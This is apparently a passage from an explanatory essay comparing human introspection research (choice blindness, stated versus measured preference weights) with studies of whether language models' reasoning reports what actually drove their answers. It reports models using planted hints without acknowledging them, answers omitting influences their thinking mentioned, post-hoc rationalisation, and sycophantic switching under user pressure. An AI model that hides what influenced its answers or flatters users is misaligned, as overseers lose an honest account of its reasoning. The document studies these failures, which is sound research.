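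*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, extended the design to reasoning models. The researchers used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the thinking text mentioned using it. On average, it did so in 25 per cent of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The thinking texts that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the hint was not omitted to save space.

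The 2026 percentages are much higher, but they don't show that models have become more open about hints, because the studies tested different models and judged the texts differently. *Lie to Me* found that changing the judging method alone could move the overall figure by 13 points.

### Counting the answers that a hint changed

An example with invented numbers shows how the percentages are calculated. A researcher asks a model 1,000 questions, each with four options, and records its answers. She then asks each question again in a new conversation, with a hint pointing to one of the three options the model didn't choose the first time.

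The model keeps its original answer to 660 questions, switches to the hinted option on 300, and switches to one of the two remaining options on 40. The hint probably didn't cause all 300 switches to the hinted option. The software picks each token partly at random, so a model can change its answer to a question without any hint. The 40 switches to the two remaining options, about 20 for each, suggest that about 20 of the 300 were probably chance as well. That leaves about 280 answers, or 28 per cent, that the hint changed.

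The researcher next reads the explanations for the 300 answers that switched to the hinted option. If 75 of them mention that the hint played a part, the raw rate of acknowledgement is 75 out of 300, or 25 per cent. The hint did not cause the 20 chance switches, so the researcher excludes them. Assuming that none of the 75 acknowledgements came from those switches, the corrected rate is 75 out of 280, or about 27 per cent. Anthropic's study made a correction of this kind. The correction is also close to the awareness ratio, for which Nisbett and Wilson subtracted the students who would have said Tide anyway.

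Both figures leave out cases where the hint points to the answer the model would have given anyway, even though the hint may make that answer more likely. A model that follows very few hints can also get a high rate of acknowledgement from a handful of answers, so the two percentages need to be read together.

The researcher should also check the answers that the hint didn't change. If the explanations claim an influence just as often there, she can't use the admissions to identify which answers the hint affected. The students who wrongly credited a word pair show that such false claims occur. A model may also name the right cause by luck, because its training text may have included experiments like these. Wang warns that a model can reproduce published experimental protocols and familiar psychological vocabulary instead of giving an explanation that tracks the decision. A model that picked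 the right-most of four identical stockings might well mention position because it was trained on descriptions of the 1977 study.

### "Yes" to a question and to its reverse

A contradiction can reveal a hidden influence that nobody planted. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", in separate conversations. Unless X and Y are the same size, exactly one answer should be "yes". Sometimes a model answered "yes" to both and wrote an argument for each. Each argument could look sound on its own, but some pairs relied on different facts about the same two things.

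A single contradiction may be a random error. A model that gets each question right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would contradict itself on 18 per cent of pairs: 9 per cent where only the first answer is right and 9 per cent where only the second is. If errors were equally likely in both directions, about half of those contradictions would be "yes" to both questions and half "no" to both. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore asked each question many times and looked for a consistent tendency to favour one answer.

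They found such pairs in 13 per cent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its thinking first. They called the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalisation. Something about the wording seems to favour an answer before the reasoning starts, and the reasoning then supports it. People who fill in questionnaires also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, but they would usually notice if they were asked to agree with opposite claims on the same page.

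The Claude model that almost never contradicted itself when questions were reversed still left out three-quarters of the hints it had used. Consistent answers to reversed questions are evidence against one kind of bias, but they don't show that the reasoning mentions everything that affected the answer.

### Not knowing a cause and not mentioning it

When an explanation leaves out a cause, the speaker may not know about it, or may know and not say so. Only the first case can be confabulation. The experiments described so far mostly can't distinguish the two cases, because the explanation omits the cause in both.

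Nisbett and Wilson concede that their shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They find better evidence against concealment in experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, which showed that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Participants persistently denied that the others had influenced them, however the researchers put the question. They had a motive to deny it, since admitting it would be shameful. But people who had only read about the experiments also thought that the presence of others would not affect whether they or anyone else helped. Those readers had nothing to hide, so it looks as though most people don't know about the effect.

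Researchers can read a model's thinking text, but they have no comparable record for the shoppers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a keyword analysis in which 87.5 per cent of thinking texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed did. So in at least 58.9 per cent of cases, the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer. Ignorance is a poor explanation for these omissions, because the model had already written about the hint and had that text as part of its input when it produced the answer.

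*Lie to Me* describes the answers as systematically suppressing what the thinking reveals. "Suppressing" may be too strong, because an answer is usually much shorter than the thinking behind it and leaves out most of its content. To show that hints are treated differently, researchers would have to compare how often answers mention them with how often answers mention ordinary considerations of similar importance. If answers repeat 29 per cent of the hints but 70 per cent of the other considerations that mattered, they are leaving out hints selectively. If both rates are 29 per cent, the shortness of the answers is enough to explain the omissions.

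Cases where even the thinking text doesn't mention the hint are harder to interpret. This happened three-quarters of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The hint changed the answer, so the computation must have used it, but a computation can use information without making it available to report. Position affected the shoppers' choices in much the same way, although they could all see where the stockings lay.

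Models can also be ignorant of why something works. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested them on technical tasks such as making a compiler produce faster programs. When models could observe little of what determined the outcome, they often made changes that worked but gave coherent explanations that named the wrong mechanism. Their rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanations. The models were explaining how a computer behaves and had no information about the real mechanism to leave out, so a fluent, mistaken explanation doesn't necessarily mean that a model is concealing something.

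An experimenter can learn more by giving the speaker a reason to tell the truth. She could offer shoppers £5 for correctly naming what had swayed them, on an anonymous form. Shoppers who still wrote about the knit would be unlikely to be hiding what they knew. For a model, she could add an instruction to report any hint that affected the answer. Since the instruction suggests that there was a hint, she would again need to compare the answers the hint changed with those it didn't. If the model reports an influence for 80 per cent of the changed answers and 78 per cent of the unchanged ones, it is merely agreeing with the suggestion. If the figures are 80 and 10 per cent, it can tell which answers the hint changed, and it probably left the hint out earlier even though it could have reported it.

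Even a gap of that size wouldn't prove privileged access. Another model that saw only the question, the hint and the final answer might work out which hints had mattered, for example when the hinted answer was so implausible that nobody would have chosen it without the hint. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers is as useful here as it was for the job application, and much easier to run on thousands of questions.

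People and models may also leave things out of their explanations for different reasons. A shopper might fear looking foolish, or might think the interviewer wasn't interested in position. Nobody knows whether a model has anything like embarrassment, but its training could have the same effect. If the people who rated its answers preferred arguments about the subject to remarks about a leaked answer key, the model would learn to leave the key out. Measurements inside the model may eventually show whether the omitted information was available to it. With people, psychologists have avoided the difficulty in another way, by swapping the choice itself and asking for reasons for an option the person never took.

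## Experiments that swap the choice

Suppose the woman picks flat A from photographs, and the letting agent then hands her a photograph of flat B and asks what she liked about it. If she praises the balcony and flat A has none, the balcony can't be why she picked flat A. A single answer can therefore show that a stated reason wasn't the real one, whereas an experimenter who plants a hidden cause has to compare groups of people.

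Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden developed experiments that swap the option a person chose for one they rejected. Many people accept the rejected option and give reasons for having chosen it, which the psychologists called choice blindness. The experiments record whether people report the swap, and researchers now disagree about how often people notice it and say nothing.

### Two faces and a hidden card

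In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces. The experimenter held up two photographs, each with a copy of the other hidden behind it, and the participant pointed to the more attractive face. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the chosen photograph with his sleeve. The participant picked up the rejected face about two seconds after last seeing the chosen one, and had to explain the choice straight away.

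Each person judged 15 pairs. The experimenter asked for reasons in six of them, and swapped the faces in three of those six. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and the rest had as long as they liked.

Participants showed some sign of noticing 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Even with unlimited time and fairly dissimilar faces, they caught no more than 27 per cent. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. These later detections brought the total to at most 26 per cent of all swaps, even counting people who also picked out faces that had not been swapped. Before explaining the trick, the experimenters had also described such an experiment and asked participants whether they would notice the swaps. Of those who had missed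 all three of their own, 84 per cent thought they would.

Some of the reasons fitted only the face in the participant's hand. *At the Heart of Attraction Lies Confusion*, an article about the study, mentions someone who said they preferred a woman because she wore earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none. Another person said the woman was smiling, which was true of the face they had chosen but not of the one they were holding. Johansson and colleagues count reasons like the smile as unquestionably truthful. That seems too quick, because the remark shows that the person remembered the smile, but not that the smile attracted them.

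Many reasons, such as "she has a nice face", would fit either face, and the swap reveals little about those. It also doesn't reveal what caused the original choice. The person who mentioned earrings may have known what was attractive about the first face while looking at it, then forgotten a few seconds later.

The researchers expected people to give vaguer and less confident reasons for swapped faces, but raters who didn't know which faces had been swapped found no difference in detail, emotion or certainty. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues looked more closely for differences with 80 new participants, who detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. They excluded the detected swaps and some unusable recordings, compared the vocabulary of the remaining 391 explanations by computer, and found very few differences. For example,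 one person explained an unswapped choice by the woman's nice eyes and neat hair, and another explained a swapped one with "I like big eyes".

The 2005 paper raises the possibility that people confabulate even when nobody has swapped anything, in which case truthful reports would be the ones that need special evidence. The similarity between explanations for swapped and unswapped choices gives this only weak support. A witness who sincerely misremembers an accident may sound just like one who remembers it correctly. People also have a limited stock of things to say about a stranger's face, and most of the short explanations in the 2006 study were only about 20 words long, so two different processes could easily produce the same remark about someone's eyes.

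### Jam, tea and moral attitudes

The effect might have depended on using unfamiliar faces, which are hard to describe and easy to forget. For *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) therefore set up a tasting stand in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. Each container was two small jars glued bottom to bottom, with a lid at each end. The experimenter turned both containers over while putting them back on the table, so when shoppers tried their favourite again and explained why they liked it, they were tasting or smelling the one they had not chosen.

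Shoppers objected at once to about 14 per cent of the swaps, for both jam and tea. They said at the end that they had noticed another 6 or 7 per cent. For about 12 per cent, they remarked that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time, but did not realise it was the wrong one. Counting all three responses as detection, shoppers detected about a third of the swaps. They detected fewer than half even when the choice was between spicy cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit.

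These shoppers rated the two samples as easy to tell apart, giving average scores of 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant very easy. The researchers had also promised half of them the product they chose as a gift, expecting this to make them more attentive. The promise made no difference to how many swaps shoppers detected with jam. With tea, shoppers who expected a gift detected 20 per cent of the swaps, compared with 46 per cent for the others.

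Hall and other colleagues later used a survey form that secretly reversed some of participants' answers to questions about moral issues. According to Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, participants detected between 33 and 50 per cent of these reversals immediately, compared with 13 per cent for faces. Other participants defended the opposite of the position they had just taken. People presumably already had opinions about the moral issues before the survey, but they had no earlier view of the strangers' faces.

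### People who notice and say nothing

Hall and colleagues thought it unlikely that their shoppers had noticed the swaps but kept quiet. They had explained the trick before asking the final question, which gave shoppers an incentive to claim they had noticed even if they hadn't. Many shoppers seemed astonished by the explanation, and those who didn't report a swap were as confident in their choice as those whose jars had stayed the right way up. These reasons are sensible, but they don't measure how many shoppers had noticed.

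Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs and chose the one they thought had done better in a photography competition. On 8 of the 30 trials, the computer then displayed the photograph they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Participants saw it for five seconds before they had to speak, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, they had to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all the pairs.

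During the experiment, participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps. On the sheet, they correctly marked 115 of the 138 swaps that they clearly hadn't reported. They wrongly marked only about 3 per cent of the other pairs, so it is hard to dismiss this result as people claiming afterwards to have been more alert than they were. The ten people who reported nothing during the experiment marked nearly seven of the eight swaps on average. Most participants had also mentioned the wrong pictures before anyone explained the trick.

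Some people kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made an error. Nine of the ten who never spoke up thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others seem to have waited until they were sure. Only 10 of the 41 participants reported the first swap they saw, but 31 marked it afterwards.

The second experiment, with 23 participants, went back to black-and-white faces, and its results were less clear. Participants reported 60 per cent of the swaps during the experiment. In a later memory test, they marked only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't reported, but they also marked only 53 per cent of those they had reported aloud, which they had certainly noticed. The test must therefore miss many swaps that people notice, so participants may have noticed more of the unreported swaps than they marked.

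We can roughly correct for this by assuming that people remember the swaps they noticed silently as well as the ones they reported, and that they mark a swap they missed no more often than they wrongly mark an unswapped pair (about 9 per cent of the time). On these assumptions, participants silently noticed about 32 of the 68 unreported swaps. They would then have marked 17 of those 32 (53 per cent) and 3 of the other 36 (9 per cent), which adds up to the observed 20. For the colour photographs, the same calculation suggests that they noticed about 133 of the 138.

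Both assumptions could be wrong. Saying "that isn't the one I chose" may help people remember a swap, in which case they silently noticed more swaps than the calculation suggests. They may also have missed a swap at the time and worked out later which picture they would never have chosen, in which case they noticed fewer. Even so, people probably notice a substantial share of the face swaps they don't report, and nearly all the unreported swaps of distinctive photographs.

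### What the pupils add

In both experiments, participants' pupils widened more when the computer displayed the wrong picture than when it displayed the right one, even on swaps that they didn't report at the time. Grassi and colleagues regard this as further evidence that participants noticed swaps without saying so. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues had earlier also found wider pupils on unreported swaps, but took them as a sign of mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap.

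Swaps that people neither reported at the time nor marked later could help us choose between these readings. If pupils widened on those too, the body might be reacting to a mismatch that the person hadn't noticed. In the first experiment, the researchers had usable pupil data for only 16 such swaps, from 11 people. The average widening fell between the averages for ordinary trials and reported swaps, and there were too few data to distinguish it from either. In the second experiment, pupils widened on such swaps. But people had forgotten roughly half of the faces they had complained about, so they may have noticed these swaps too and then forgotten them. The memory test is therefore better evidence of silent noticing than the pupil data.

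### How much of the original claim survives

Participants in these later experiments faced eight swaps and had five seconds to look at each wrong picture before speaking, whereas those in the 2005 study faced three and had to answer at once. People at a computer can also plausibly blame a malfunction, while those who have just watched a card slide across the table may find it easier to doubt their own memory. Grassi and colleagues accept that people's reasons for keeping quiet may differ between the two situations, but see no reason why silent noticing should happen only at a computer. That seems fair, though it doesn't show how many of the 2005 participants noticed a swap and kept quiet. Their poor performance when they sorted through the faces afterwards no longer settles whether they had noticed, since people forget such faces even when they have noticed the swap.

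People can also explain a wrong choice while knowing that their reasons are made up. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two wrong pictures, but assumed they were part of the experiment and gave reasons for choosing them. This is closer to arguing an assigned side in a debate than to confabulation, in which the speaker doesn't know the account is made up.

Other participants appear to have changed their minds. One said that both pictures looked similar but the one now on the screen looked more vivid. That may be an accurate reason for preferring it now, even though it can't explain the earlier choice. A swap can also affect later choices between the same faces, which suggests that participants who accept the swapped face are sometimes doing more than being polite. People were more likely to report a swap if they had been confident in their choice, which fits the idea that those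 with only a slight preference were content to accept the alternative.

People also seem more likely to notice a swap when they care about the choice and know the options well. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 per cent of swaps. The original experiments show that adults can give fluent reasons for a choice they didn't make, in some cases apparently without noticing the swap, but not that they do this 87 per cent of the time or would do it when choosing a flat.

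### Whether the experimenter seems competent

If an experimenter seems competent, it is reasonable to trust the card he hands over more than a two-second-old memory of a stranger's face. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested whether this trust affects how often people report a swap. In three experiments, they gave participants signs that the experimenter was competent or incompetent, either before or during the choices. Participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

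This may be because people who expect mistakes check the picture more carefully and so notice more swaps. Or they may notice the same number but find it less awkward to point out an error to someone who has already made several. Choice blindness is real but depends on trust if the first explanation is right, while the second implies that much of it is people politely not mentioning swaps they noticed. In either case, a percentage from one laboratory partly measures how people treated the experimenter there.

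People may also infer what they chose from clues such as the movement they made. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found roughly the reverse of choice blindness. Participants who received the face they wanted, but through an incorrect action, rejected it with very high confidence. In the card trick, the wrong face comes from the side the participant pointed to, so the movement supports the deception. A person who says "this is the one I chose" may be sensibly inferring this from where they pointed, without recalling the face.

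### Raters who explain the reply they rejected

Companies that develop language models pay people to say which of two replies is better, then train the models to produce the kind of reply people prefer. In a March 2026 preprint, Wu tested for choice blindness in this kind of work. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies. After about half of their choices, they saw a new page with a single reply, labelled as the one they had chosen as better, and were asked to explain the choice in writing. For each person, four of these pages showed the reply they had rejected.

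Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent). In one swap, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a reply about the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The page then displayed the other reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate, and quoted the part about brightness.

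Such clear cases were a minority, however. Wu had language models sort the explanations by which reply they matched, and then checked the results by hand:

| What the explanation matched | Number out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The person said that this was not their choice | 18 |
| Something found only in the swapped reply | 42 |
| Something found only in the reply they had chosen | 69 |
| Nothing specific in either reply | 71 |

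The 69 explanations that matched the original choice count against treating all 182 unreported swaps as confabulation. Wu takes them as signs of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that these people had just read both replies, knew which one they had picked, and wrote their reasons without rereading the page. If so, they hadn't accepted the wrong reply, and their reasons may have been true. The clearest evidence of confabulation is the 42 explanations, or 21 per cent of all swaps, that matched only the swapped reply. Even that figure may be too high, since nine people who never objected to a swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

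Wu argues that choice blindness also threatens the training of models. To measure the risk, Wu deliberately reversed some of the human judgements used to train two small programs to score replies. Reversing 16 per cent of the judgements in one program, and 33 per cent in the other, halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse replies. At lower rates of reversal, the usual test of accuracy barely detected the damage.

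That is a useful warning about errors in training data, but it has little to do with whether people notice a swap. The website recorded each person's choice before it displayed the wrong reply, and companies that collect such judgements have no reason to swap anything. A rater who misses a swap may still have made the right choice originally. The missed swaps may mean that raters had only weak preferences. They agreed with the existing judgements of these replies only 56 per cent of the time, and chance would give about 50.

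### Models told that they chose the other reply

Wu then gave a version of the task to 15 language models. For each of 200 pairs of replies, every model chose one reply and explained why. In the next message, the experimenter thanked the model for preferring the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger.

Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in between 4.1 and 33 per cent. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that reply A was unhelpful and repetitive, and chose reply B. When the experimenter falsely told the model that it had preferred A, it wrote that A was focused, clear and relevant, and that B introduced a confusing tangent.

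The model's first answer was still in the conversation, so to catch the error it only had to compare "Choice: B" with a later message that mentioned A. A person in the card experiment has to remember a face that is no longer in view. The low figures therefore don't show that most models know their own choices better than people do. A closer human equivalent would be to let participants write down which face they chose, and why, and keep the note in front of them while they looked at the swapped card. Most people would presumably object to the swap then too.

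In another condition, each model first gave only the letter of its choice, with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1, whose thinking text Wu had removed in both conditions, then accepted the false statement in 51.7 per cent of trials, compared with 1.5 per cent when it had explained its choice. Four of the 15 models became significantly more likely to accept the statement, while six still caught it almost every time. Wu concludes that some models detect the error by superficially matching the new message against their earlier explanation.

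That may be right, but the letter was still there, so R1 had all the information it needed. The earlier explanation may have helped by making the contradiction more obvious, since a paragraph on the faults of reply A is harder to reconcile with a preference for A than a single letter is. Or R1 may have read the message as a correction to its answer and accepted it. The experiment doesn't show how the explanation made a difference, only that it did.

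Deleting the first answer wouldn't make the task equivalent to the human one either. A person who loses their note of a choice may still remember it. A model normally has only the text of the conversation, so after the deletion it could only compare the replies again and work out which one it would probably have chosen. A model that chooses B in 95 of 100 fresh conversations has good grounds to doubt someone who says it chose A, but one that chooses B in 52 has hardly any. The test would therefore measure how consistent the model's choices are, rather than whether it remembers them. Experimenters can also rewrite the earlier answer so that the record is false, in which case rereading it doesn't help.

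### Giving way to open pressure

Wu also tried open pressure, in which the experimenter correctly stated which reply the model had chosen but added that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving way was 91.4 per cent. (Wu left out the other two models because a programming error had mixed a false statement about the choice into the pressure.) Many of the 13 had almost always corrected the experimenter's calm false statement about which reply they had chosen.

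Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. It differs from choice blindness in both people and models. If the letting agent says to the woman, "So you chose flat B," and she goes along with it, she may have lost track of what she chose. If he says, "I know you chose flat A, but flat B is much better," and she switches, she knows what she chose and has changed her answer. Models that correct the first kind of statement but switch after the second can evidently use the record of their choice, so forgetting can't explain the switch.

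Changing an answer under pressure can be reasonable, because a user's opinion is some evidence about which reply that user would find helpful. But the models switched even though the experimenter gave no argument for the other reply. If a model then explains its new choice entirely by the merits of that reply, it leaves out the message that apparently caused the switch, much as models leave out hints when they explain their answers to questions. Researchers could count how often this happens, as they have with hints.

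## Comparisons of stated weights with measured weights

Researchers plant a hidden cause or swap a choice to expose mistakes in how people explain their choices. A woman who knows why she chose flat A can do little to prove it in these experiments, beyond naming the coffee or objecting to the swap. Researchers can give her a fairer test by measuring how strongly each feature of the flats affects her choices, then asking her to estimate those effects. Her estimates can be right, wrong or somewhere in between.

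### Working out weights from choices

An attribute weight is a number for how strongly one feature of an option counts in a choice. Suppose the letting agent's flats differ only in rent, which runs from £900 to £1,300 a month, and in direct sun, which runs from two to seven hours a day. The woman makes three choices:

| Brighter flat | Cheaper flat | Her choice | What it implies about an extra hour of sun |
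|---|---|---|---|
| £1,050, 6 hours | £950, 3 hours | Brighter | Worth more than £33 a month to her |
| £1,200, 5 hours | £1,000, 3 hours | Cheaper | Worth less than £100 |
| £1,070, 6 hours | £950, 4 hours | Brighter | Worth more than £60 |

An hour of sun is therefore worth between £60 and £100 a month to her. The brightest flat gets five more hours than the darkest, worth £300 to £500, and the cheapest flat costs £400 less than the most expensive. So light accounts for between 43 and 56 per cent of the total weight, and rent for the rest.

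Her report matches her choices if she says that light and rent counted about equally, but not if she says that rent counted for 80 per cent. With those weights, five hours of sun would be worth only £100 to her, or £20 an hour, and she would have taken the cheaper flat all three times.

Real people are less consistent, so researchers collect more choices and estimate the weights that make those choices most likely. In the usual method, logistic regression, the chance of choosing the brighter flat is 1/(1 + e^−s), where *s* is the weight for light times the flat's advantage in light, minus the weight for rent times its disadvantage in rent. The advantage and disadvantage are each measured as a fraction of the full range. In the third choice, the brighter flat is ahead by 2/5 on light and behind by 120/400 on rent. If both weights are 4, *s* is 0.4 and she takes the brighter flat about 60 per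 cent of the time. If both are 20, *s* is 2 and she takes it about 88 per cent of the time. Her trade-off is the same in both cases because it depends on the ratio of the weights, but she follows it more reliably when the weights are larger.

These weights depend on which flats are on offer. If every rent had been within £20 of £1,000, rent would have had little effect on her choices, however short of money she was. Someone who says "rent matters most to me" may be right in general even if rent mattered little in the choices she has just made. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, therefore told participants to report the weights they had used rather than how important each attribute seemed to them now.

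The attributes also have to vary independently. *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that options outside the laboratory usually differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference drove a choice. If the bright flats were also the quiet ones, the agent couldn't tell from her choices which of the two she was paying for. When an experimenter shuffles the attributes at random, a weight estimates how much changing one of them changes the choice. The weight is then evidence about a cause, though it bears only on the first answer in a why-chain.

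Researchers usually correlate stated weights with measured weights. With only two attributes, the correlation would almost always be 1 or −1, so the experiments need more than two.

### A hundred choices between homes

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that used this design, with 1,144 people in the final samples. In the first two, participants chose between pairs of imaginary rental homes, described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, they chose between real films, described by attributes such as the quality of the plot and dialogue, and then had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The other two studies tested outside observers.

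Each participant made 100 choices and had to wait seven seconds before each one, to discourage clicking without reading. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't mention that they would have to report it. They then rated how much they had cared about each attribute and answered some other questions.

The woman in the example chose by adding up weighted attributes, but not everyone does. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts. Some people go by a single attribute. Others treat each attribute as either relevant or irrelevant, and give all the relevant ones equal weight. A third shortcut is to consider which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much. Suppose flat A gets four more hours of sun, while flat B is £5 cheaper and a minute nearer the station. A woman who cares equally about all three and considers the size of each difference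 would probably take flat A. If she only counts advantages, she would take flat B because it is better on two of the three attributes.

The third short cut can be combined with either of the others or with graded weights, which makes six methods. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices, penalising the more flexible ones, and calculated how probable each method was. When they tested this procedure on simulated choosers whose methods and weights they knew, it identified the right short cuts for more than 80 per cent and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only 40 per cent of the real participants seemed to use the full method of graded weights and graded differences.

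For the average participant, stated and measured weights correlated at 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films. Around half of the participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, so they could get a correlation of 1 by naming it. Without participants who used a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants' accuracy didn't come only from knowing which attributes they had ignored, because the averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42 when the researchers kept just each person's three most heavily weighted attributes.

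People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which of the short cuts they had used, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages, from participants who reported their weights perfectly to some who did worse than chance. However, a correlation over nine attributes is a noisy measure of any one person. Morris and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from tests of attention and reasoning, experience of renting homes or choosing films, and questionnaires about how well participants thought they understood themselves. None of these measures predicted it.

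### Deciders and paid observers

People might report their weights accurately by guessing well. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that people explain their choices much as an outsider would, so Morris and colleagues recruited outsiders as observers. Each observer went through one earlier participant's 100 choices. For each choice, they looked at both options for seven seconds, learned which one the participant had taken and pressed the same button. They then answered the same questions about that participant's weights and shortcuts. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

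The deciders' correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the observers' correlations were about 0.63 and 0.32. The deciders' reports also accounted for twice as much of the variation in measured weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. An outsider can therefore learn a good deal about someone's weights by watching them choose, but the deciders knew more, which is evidence of privileged access.

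The source of the deciders' advantage is less certain. A decider might already know that she hates small homes, and say so without recalling any of the 100 choices. If such theories about themselves explained the deciders' advantage, observers of a similar age, sex and background to the decider should have guessed better than other observers, and people with more experience of renting should have reported their weights more accurately. Neither was the case. But a personal theory needn't have much to do with demographics, and Morris and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out this explanation. They suggest altering people's choices with a subtle visual cue whose effect nobody would predict, then asking what changed, because someone relying on a theory about herself would miss the change.

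### Why the older results were gloomier

Before publishing, Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and measured weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, averaging 0.32.

Some of that pessimism came from older studies of weights, which assumed that everyone weighs the differences between options and adds them up. If someone only counts how many advantages each option has, a model based on the size of every difference will estimate the wrong weights for them, and their correct report will look mistaken.

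The stockings experiment had no such model, but its task also differed from those in the newer studies. Participants in the newer studies saw every attribute written in a table, and the researchers asked only about those attributes. A shopper would not list position in a row as a feature of stockings. Morris and colleagues concede that influences may be harder to notice when nobody has spelled them out. They also excluded anyone who chose the option on the same side more than 80 per cent of the time. That is a sensible way to remove people who weren't reading, but it means the results provide little evidence about whether people can detect their own bias towards one side.

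Repetition may also have helped participants report their weights accurately. After thirty or forty similar choices, a participant may settle on a rule such as "take the bigger one unless the traffic is terrible". By Ericsson and Simon's account, she should be able to report this rule because she has had it in mind throughout. A shopper who makes a single choice has had no time to form one. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that many low-stakes choices in a row may have pushed people towards simple methods that are easy to report, but they answer that participants who used more complicated methods were also accurate.

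The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The woman could know that light and rent counted about equally in her judgements of a hundred flats without knowing that the smell of coffee decided her judgement of one of them.

### Fourteen choices on two days

Cash and Oppenheimer were also worried about the effect of making people choose a hundred times. In their first study, people made only 14 choices, each between three homes that varied in price, commute, schools and three other attributes. They then divided 100 per cent among the six attributes according to how much each had counted. Of the 272 participants, 239 came back a day or two later and repeated the task with different homes.

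Reported and measured weights correlated at 0.54 on the first occasion and 0.53 on the second. These correlations are much lower than 0.80, but the two studies calculated them differently. Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights within each person. If nearly everyone cares more about size than about the kitchen, a participant can get a fairly high correlation just by saying what most people would say, which is one reason they needed observers. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated the weights across people, one attribute at a time. Their method tests whether those who claim to care most about schools give schools more weight than others do, and participants can't improve that correlation just by knowing what people generally want.

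The measured weights were also unstable. They correlated at only 0.47 from one session to the next, while the reports correlated at 0.76. By the standard formula, two measures with these reliabilities would correlate at only about 0.60 (the square root of 0.47 × 0.76) even if everyone knew their own weights perfectly, so the observed 0.54 is close to the maximum. But this calculation may overstate how well people know their weights, because it assumes all the instability is measurement noise. Cash and Oppenheimer traced much of it to people applying their preferences differently on the two days, and think this may itself reflect poor self-knowledge.

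The weights people reported predicted their choices of home nearly as well as measured weights did. Weights measured in one session predicted about 83 per cent of the choices in the other, and reported weights predicted about 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The 81 per cent does not come from the reports alone, because the researchers used the choices to work out which level of each attribute a person liked best.

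People can also correct a measurement of their preferences. In *From Weights to Words*, a program inferred participants' preferences from their choices in moral dilemmas (450 people) or between films (449 people), then described them in ordinary language. When participants edited the description, the program got better at predicting choices it had not used for the inference. They evidently knew something about their preferences that the program had missed, though an outsider might have spotted some of the same errors.

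### Weights hidden in a model's training

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) measures language models' weights in the same way, using their choices between hotel rooms. It converts the weights into prices, such as how many extra Hong Kong dollars a model would pay for a harbour view. The results mostly made sense, with positive weights for attractive features and a negative one for price. Every model also favoured either option A or option B regardless of what the rooms were like, much as the shoppers favoured the right-most stockings.

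A model's stated weights may match its measured weights only because both reflect what people usually want, which the model learned from human writing.

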